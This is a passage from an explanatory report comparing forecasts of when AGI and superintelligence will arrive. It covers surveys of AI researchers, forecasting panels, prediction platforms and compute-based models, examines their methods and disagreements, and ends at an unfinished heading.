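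### Asking for a year or for a chance

Grace and colleagues also asked for forecasts in two ways. They asked half the respondents for the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half for the chance of HLMI existing within 10, 20 and 40 years, as AI Impacts explains on its research wiki.

The two sets of questions produced different forecasts, although both cover three points on the same probability curve. A researcher who answers "20 years" when asked how long until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of existing should also answer "50%" when asked the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave chances put it 34 years away, in 2057.

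Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found the same effect, and nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate. The difference may be partly because unsure people tend to give low probabilities. An unsure researcher might say there is a 20% chance of HLMI within 20 years. If asked for the year with an even chance, the same researcher has to name one, and 2040 may seem reasonable. Offering periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may also suggest that all three are sensible answers. The survey team used 40 by mistake in an earlier round and kept it so that the results would stay comparable, though their other questions used 50.

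Grace and colleagues give the two versions of the question equal weight, so their combined date of 2047 falls between the 2040 and 2057 given by the two halves of the sample. The wording can't explain why the date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because even the later 2023 answer, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

Questions about risk have given more consistent results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics of the survey that four differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes got median answers of 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. That difference would hardly change anyone's plans, while a difference of 17 years matters more to a government deciding when to have new laws ready.

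### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gives only three points on the curve, so the researchers fill in the rest with a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves in which one number sets the shape and another stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period.

In the simplest case, the chance of arrival is the same every year. If the median is 20 years away, the chance of arrival within *t* years is then

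F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/20)

which gives 10% after 3 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 66. A respondent who gave exactly those three answers would get this curve. One who answered 15, 20 and 25 years would get a narrow hump around the 20-year mark instead. Most sets of three answers don't match any gamma curve exactly, so a computer finds the closest one.

A gamma distribution can't represent some beliefs. For example, a researcher might think that today's methods have a 40% chance of succeeding within five years but that, if they fail, AI will be stuck for a century. That forecast has two peaks, and a gamma distribution has at most one. A gamma distribution also can't represent the belief that HLMI may never arrive, because its cumulative probability always approaches 100%. When respondents wrote "never" instead of a number of years, the survey team entered 100 million years.

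To combine the curves, the researchers average the chances that they give for each year:

pooled chance by year t = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N

Averaging respondents' probabilities is different from taking the middle respondent's date, which is what Müller and Bostrom did. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 2%, 15%, 35%, 98% and 100%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date. But the middle researcher gives only a 35% chance by then, so that researcher's own 50% date would be later. In the real survey, 2047 is also the median of the pooled curve, and the typical respondent's own median could be quite different.

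Comparing a median with an average can make researchers look more inconsistent than they are. 80,000 Hours reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. This is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the early 2030s, since HLMI could do that job along with all the others. But the HLMI figure comes from an average, which a confident minority can raise a great deal without moving the median. That may explain part of the conflict, and the different wording of the questions may explain more.

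In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalyses the data and rates possible changes to the analysis by how much they would affect the result and how confident he is that they would be improvements. He thinks more flexible curves would be better than gamma distributions but would hardly change the result. Using the median instead of the average would change it a lot, but he has very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

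Adamczewski is much surer that reports should show the range of responses. For the five invented researchers, a report would say that the middle three put the chance by 2047 anywhere from 15% to 98%. Readers would then see that the group disagrees strongly, which they can't tell from "50% by 2047". In the actual survey, some researchers gave dates within a few years and others gave dates centuries away.

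AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

Adamczewski also recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. If the two questions describe the same event, there is no good reason to report only the one with the earlier date. The rough estimate above puts FAOL at 15–20% by 2047. If the two questions get equal weight, the combined chance by 2047 is about a third, compared with a half for HLMI alone. If each respondent counts equally, it is about 40%, because more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Either way, the combined forecast reaches 50% later than 2047, perhaps much later. The argument against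 combining them is that respondents may have had different events in mind, such as a machine in a laboratory and a machine in every workplace, in which case the combined forecast would describe neither.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey responded, so some critics put little weight on its results. If people who expect dramatic progress are more willing to answer, the published dates will be too early. For example, if the respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but the other 85% would have given it 30%, the figure for everyone would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%.

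Grace and colleagues reply that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys sent to so many people, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Their precautions are a better answer. They described the survey vaguely in the invitations, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about advanced AI. They offered everyone $50 after finding in a trial that payment substantially increased responses, presumably including some from people with little interest in the subject. And 95% of the responses were complete, so few people seem to have quit after seeing what the questions were about.

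They also looked for signs of bias in the data and found none large enough to change the results much. This makes a large bias less likely, although it can't show what the people who never replied would have said. The wording of the questions affects the answers so much that it is probably the more serious problem.

The forecast date also depends on which researchers are surveyed. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. The 2023 round went only to people who had published in 2022, which left out people at AI companies whose work is kept secret. They may know more about what the next models can do.

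Grace and colleagues point out another limitation, which would remain even if everyone surveyed had responded. Their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and experts in other fields have often predicted poorly.

### From HLMI to far better AI

None of the three rounds from 2016 to 2023 produced a date for superintelligence. Instead, some respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and say what would happen next. The table gives the median answers.

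| Chance of this happening after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

AI that is "vastly better" than people at all professions is close to Bostrom's original definition of superintelligence. The respondents thought such AI was unlikely within two years of HLMI but more likely than not within thirty. If the chance rises evenly between those two points, it passes 50% about 24 years after HLMI, which is consistent with what the experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom expected a decade earlier.

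These answers hardly changed in seven years, even when the expected date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded many researchers that human-level AI was closer, but not that superintelligence would follow it any faster. By their reasoning, the expected date for superintelligence should also have moved about thirteen years earlier.

The 2023 figures give a rough minimum of 30% for the chance of superintelligence by 2077. This is the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 multiplied by the 60% chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI. The true figure would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and still lead to superintelligence by 2077. The calculation mixes an average with a median and assumes that the time from HLMI to superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. Starting from the FAOL date instead of the HLMI date would give a much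 lower figure.

The respondents thought explosive technological progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI over both periods. The first could happen without the second, because millions of copies of a machine only slightly better than people could speed up science enormously.

Grace and colleagues also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In their version, AI systems that do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being right. The 20% chance of explosive progress within two years is much lower, but that estimate covers a shorter period and concerns what will happen rather than what could. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility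 seriously.

Other large surveys of AI researchers have focused on attitudes rather than dates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that examined whether public debate about AI reflects their opinions. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question did not mention a date, so researchers could agree whether they expected AGI within a few years or a few centuries.

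## What forecasting panels, AI safety leaders and prediction platforms say

In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. Several smaller groups made more recent forecasts in 2026, and their dates for AGI range from 2030 to the late 2050s.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute asked the panel about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

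Under the institute's strict definition, an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system that met this standard in every such occupation except diplomacy would not qualify. The AGI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so if a lawyer charges £200 to check a contract, the AI can cost up to £1,000. It must also be commercially available, which excludes a system that a company keeps for its own research.

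The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. The panel might not agree until well after the system appears, because its members would want evidence from many occupations.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

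The experts' 2050 is therefore a conditional date. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

A 50% overall chance falls halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057 rather than 2050.

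The figure of 2057 is approximate for two reasons. The calculation assumes that the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, but the experts' answers imply that it rises more slowly over time, which would put the halfway point slightly earlier. It also combines medians from two separate questions. Suppose one expert answers 95% and 2035, another 80% and 2070, and a third 50% and 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, but none of the three gave that pair of answers. Only the individual responses would show the panel's true median. The institute's summary gives no 25% or 75% dates for superforecasters. If their uncertainty is distributed like the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

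Superforecasters used to expect AGI later. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, about 30 of them estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median answers as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100. LEAP's superforecasters put the chance at about 40% by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure for 2050, and at 80% by 2100, only slightly above the earlier 74%. The comparison is loose because the people and the questions differ, but it suggests that superforecasters have become much more confident that AGI will arrive by mid-century and only slightly more confident that it will arrive by 2100.

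LEAP's experts think AI could change the world before it meets this definition. The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be on the scale of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be on the scale of the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table. Some of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, but the strict definition probably explains much of it, because AI could transform medicine and engineering while still doing worse than a good diplomat.

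The next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt with AI's possible harms and benefits.

### Metaculus and its four tests

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its main question about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, sets out four conditions that a single AI system must meet:

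1. It passes a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it.
2. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
3. It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

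The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe its progress on the car, which rules out a bundle of separate programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, its developers credibly state that it meets the conditions, or a committee of three decides that it does.

The exam and programming conditions should no longer be difficult for models that can prove open theorems and work on software for hours. The date therefore depends mainly on the model car and the Turing test, and on whether anyone arranges them. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it requires robotic skills, which lag behind other abilities and which most remote jobs don't need. It also considers the definition too lenient because it doesn't require a system to complete long projects or have original scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four tests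 and still be unable to do most remote work.

The median forecast has moved both earlier and later. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the medians for 2021 to 2023.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 2049 | – |
| 2022 | – | 2037 | – |
| 2023 | – | 2033 | – |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
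| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Between February and October 2025, the Metaculus median moved more than three years later. A median tends to move later as time passes without the milestone, but only eight months had passed, so forecasters must also have become more doubtful. During 2026 the median moved earlier again, and the latest one is only seven months later than the one from February 2025. The date by which forecasters see a 75% chance has moved even more, from 2045 to 2036 in about a year, so those who expected a long wait seem to have changed their minds the most.

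### Where "AGI in 2033, superintelligence in 2035" comes from

People often cite Metaculus for AGI in 2033 and superintelligence two or three years later. The AGI date matches the October 2025 median for the main question, which appears alongside a related question by Anthony (2020). The wait comes from a separate question by casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which had a median answer of 32.6 months in October 2025. Adding that to June 2033 gives early 2036, which people round to 2035 or 2036.

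This calculation uses the wrong starting point, because the 32.6 months begin when *weak* AGI arrives, an easier milestone with its own Metaculus question. In October 2025, forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Counting from that date puts superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before the date for AGI.

| | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI (median) | September 2027 | September 2027 |
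| AGI (median) | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Wait from weak AGI to superintelligence (median) | 32.6 months | 28.1 months |
| Superintelligence, counting from AGI by mistake | Early 2036 | Early 2033 |
| Superintelligence, counting from weak AGI | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The dates in the last row and the AGI medians can't both be right, because superintelligence can't come before AGI on Metaculus' definitions. For this question, superintelligence means AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. It can do this by designing other systems, such as robots that beat professional footballers. An AI that capable could certainly build a model car, so it should pass the four tests for AGI.

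Part of the problem is that adding medians usually gives the wrong date. The middle half of the latest forecast for the wait runs from 8 to 117 months, or from May 2028 to June 2037 if the wait starts in September 2027. Different people also answer the two questions. Only 357 have forecast the wait, compared with about 1,900 for AGI, and the smaller group may expect faster progress.

Forecasters predicted a shorter wait, 22.4 months, for a "superintelligent oracle", which usually means a system that only answers questions. This is consistent with physical skills such as football taking longer, although the uncertainty in both forecasts is far larger than the ten-month difference.

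Metaculus therefore doesn't provide a reliable date for superintelligence. Its forecasters expect superintelligence a few years after weak AGI, with about a one in four chance that it takes nearly a decade or more. The question also requires a system only to equal the best humans, which falls short of Good's and Bostrom's definitions.

### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers.

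The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. Like AI Impacts, they asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. About a fifth of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and nearly three quarters did so for 2035. Forty-eight people also gave a date for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

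These dates include physical work. One respondent pointed out that jobs needing a human-like body, such as builder, barber and restaurant server, probably make up more than 10% of roles, so AI could not reach 90% without capable robots. Another would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

The main objection to the survey is that it reached people who were likely to expect AGI soon. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career trying to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Researchers who worry mostly about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. If a field is evenly split between people who expect AGI around 2033 and people who expect it around 2060, and the first group is four times as likely to go into AI safety, 80% of the safety researchers will expect AGI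 around 2033.

One critic also argued that the guests came largely from one school of thought, and that the organisers had given them essays by some of its central figures. The organisers accepted that the group was selective but doubted that the essays had much effect, since many people probably answered before seeing them.

Respondents who gave earlier dates for AGI tended to give higher chances of an existential catastrophe, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. If the link is equally weak among AI experts in general, choosing people for their concern about catastrophe would make the dates only a little earlier. However, the link could be much stronger in the wider field, because almost everyone at the summit was already worried. A correlation usually looks weaker in a group that varies so little, just as height seems to matter less among professional basketball players.

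AI Impacts' respondents disagreed far more than the safety leaders did. In 2023, the middle half of their dates for a 50% chance of full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The latest answer from any safety leader, 2045, would have been among the earliest quarter of those dates. AI Impacts asked about *all* tasks or occupations, and did so more than two years earlier, so the safety leaders' narrower range isn't entirely due to who attended. Even so, their answers don't represent the range of opinion among people who study AI.

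### Sentinel's forecast for superintelligence

Sentinel's team of forecasters scans millions of news items a week for early signs of large-scale catastrophes. Unlike LEAP and the safety leaders, they have forecast superintelligence directly. They define it as AI that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", which is the single-expert standard with a clear margin. Their forecast assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development and no catastrophe interrupts it.

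In spring 2026, the five forecasters' medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The group's date was the middle one, 2031, which Sentinel first printed as 2039 by mistake and later corrected. The average is nearly 2036. Even the forecasters with early dates were quite unsure. The earliest date any of them gave for a 10% chance was October 2027, and at least one gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would never arrive.

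In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. With five forecasters, a median of 2028 means that at least three said 2028 or earlier, which none had done in the spring. If the same five people took part, at least three must have moved their dates earlier by two years or more within months. The article links the early dates to signs that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

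A new date from such a small group is better evidence of which way well-informed forecasters are moving than of the exact year. Sentinel's wording is also ambiguous, since "much better" could mean a slight but reliable lead or one as large as a grandmaster's over a beginner. When a reader suggested a more concrete definition, Sentinel replied that greater precision was not worth the trouble in a regular newsletter. The reader answered that their own date could be a few years or a few centuries away, depending on the definition.

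### Whether definitions or respondents explain the spread

The safety leaders' date of 2033 is about 24 years earlier than the unconditional date of about 2057 for LEAP's experts. Who answered probably explains more of this gap than how each group's question defined AGI. The safety leaders' AGI has to do physical work, which should make it arrive later, but LEAP's has to beat the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation and convince most of a panel, which should delay it too. For the definitions to explain the whole gap, the last occupations and the panel's agreement would have to take more than two decades longer than automating 90% of all jobs, including physical ones. That is possible, but nobody can measure exactly how much each factor contributes, because no group answered both questions.

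Other comparisons support this. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters and the safety leaders both gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, even though their definitions, passing four short tests and automating 90% of jobs respectively, have little in common. Both groups include many people with a strong interest in AI, and they may have been answering a vaguer question about when AI will become extremely capable.

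80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who, by its account, used the same definition as Metaculus. The 33 in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by around 2050. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record and much more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. The gap of about twenty years is partly due to timing, because Samotsvety answered in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed many people's minds.

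When similar people consider different milestones, their dates change less. Metaculus forecasters expect AGI about three years after weak AGI, and leaving out physical work moved the safety leader's date by one to three years. Wording can matter much more among AI researchers in general, whose dates for AI Impacts' two nearly identical milestones were 69 years apart. People who rarely forecast AI may depend more on what a question brings to mind.

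People with little interest in AI may also know less about it, so choosing them instead would not solve the problem of selection. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. Less specialised groups don't always give later dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members and the general public when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A group that expects AGI early may be biased, well informed or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

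During 2026, Metaculus' date for AGI and Sentinel's for superintelligence each moved earlier by about three years, so the older forecasts in this table may be out of date.

| Source | Date asked | Milestone | AGI date (50% chance) | ASI date (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if it happens before 2100; about 2057 overall | – |
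| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 if it happens before 2100 | – |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could automate more than 90% of roles, including physical ones | 2033 | – |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | One system passes four tests | 2033 | – |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Four tests for AGI; at least equal to the best humans at everything for ASI | November 2030 | No direct date; 28 months after weak AGI |
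| Sentinel | Spring 2026 | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task, if nothing slows development | – | 2031 |
| Sentinel | Reported November 2026 | Superhuman AI | – | About 2028 |

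## Forecasts built on measured AI progress

Another way to forecast a date is to extrapolate from how fast AI is improving. The crudest version uses revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenues of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But growth in every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate that AGI had arrived.

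The AI Futures Project mainly extrapolates AI's abilities instead. It released its current forecasting model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since.

### From a measurement to a date

The calculation has four steps:

1. The forecasters choose a measure of AI's ability and estimate how it rises with effective compute.
2. They guess what value of that measure a milestone requires, and so how much effective compute it needs.
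3. They project effective compute forward from trends in computing power, research staff and algorithms.
4. They let the simulated AI speed up research as it improves, which makes effective compute grow faster. The milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

A computer repeats this many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results gives a probability distribution.

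The earliest milestone is Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project at first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AC would take. But in December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo was unsure whether AC would require an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, choosing one over the other moves the date by nearly three and a half years.

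The shape of the trend affects the forecast even more. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must eventually become infinite, so the doublings must speed up. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's inputs gave AC in 2029. With a constant doubling time, they gave 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time was about four months, as is typical of recent models.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two measures, the leading company's revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, which they prefer, is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

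uplift after *t* months − 1 = (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The part of the uplift above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028. The table shows the formula's results for other inputs.

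| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed for AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The threshold affects the forecast much less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, delays AC by about four months. Today's uplift matters far more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Using the highest of these figures instead of the lowest changes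 the date of AC by more than two and a half years.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

Once AI can do all the coding, researchers still have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste". Eli Lifland's median estimate in August was that the best human researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when its research taste matches that of the best human researchers. The time from AC to SAR depends on how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much the speedup in coding helps when computing power limits the number of experiments.

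After SAR, better research taste produces better AI, which has better research taste. This loop accelerates if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the December 2025 version's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. Growing computing power also contributes to progress, so superintelligence can arrive even if the loop doesn't accelerate, but in some simulations the explosion stalls until more computing power becomes available. The August version made very fast explosions rarer by including the time it takes to train a new AI model before a better algorithm becomes useful.

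The model has separate milestones for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and ASI. TED-AI has to match the top human experts, while ASI has to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. In chess, for example, if the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the world's best player had 2,850, an ASI would need a rating of 3,550.

The simulation tracks AI's ability to do AI research and then converts it into general ability, a step the project calls "very rough". The dates for TED-AI and ASI are therefore less well supported than those for AC, and it is disputed whether SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI.

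### Where judgement enters

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the project describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". In August, Kokotajlo found it striking that his estimates from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for AC. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be from three independent measurements, because he chose the inputs for all three estimates. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before he settled on uplift figures for the full model.

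The forecasters then adjust the results. In December 2025, the model's median for AC was late 2030 with Lifland's inputs, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland thought a similar adjustment in April 2025 had turned out well. But Lifland raised the chance of reaching ASI within three years of AC from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo moved his dates a year later than the model's, although his intuition was that AC could not be more than five years away.

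### Revisions in both directions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. That was the group's most likely year at the time, but their medians were later. The table lists the medians since then for each milestone.

| Date of forecast | Full automation of coding | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030 | – | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
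| December 2025 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 | Kokotajlo 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 | – |
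| November 2026 | – | All authors: probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The coding milestone used in April 2025, "superhuman coder", was somewhat harder to reach than AC, so Lifland's forecast moved later by slightly more than the difference between the dates.

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates mostly because its method was corrected, not because AI progress was stalling. With median inputs, the old model put superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that better algorithms never get harder to find, and the model also contained a programming error. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, one from slower expected growth in computing power and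 staff, and one from new estimates of other inputs.

New evidence played a larger part in the move back towards earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened a similar estimate to 4.5. Judgement also contributed, as Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one.

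The August forecasts also use a slightly different assumption, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then the forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The change by itself makes the dates earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

### How wide the ranges are

The medians do not show the very large differences in uncertainty. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for AC ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Lifland's 80% interval for ASI could not have ended before 2085, because an AI that far outdoes the best humans at virtually everything must also be able to code. Kokotajlo was more confident but still gave a 6% chance that AGI would not exist by 2050.

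By August 2026 the intervals for AC were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' earliest plausible dates are within five months of each other, but Lifland's 90% date is forty years later than Kokotajlo's, a disagreement that a combined forecast for the project would hide.

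### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November 2026 update relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

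METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also unsurprising |
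| Scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide.

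METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

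Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and state which findings depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so an outside researcher with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

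Anthropic was more cautious in a securities filing that week, saying that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026) quotes the filing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* but thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### The November 2026 forecast

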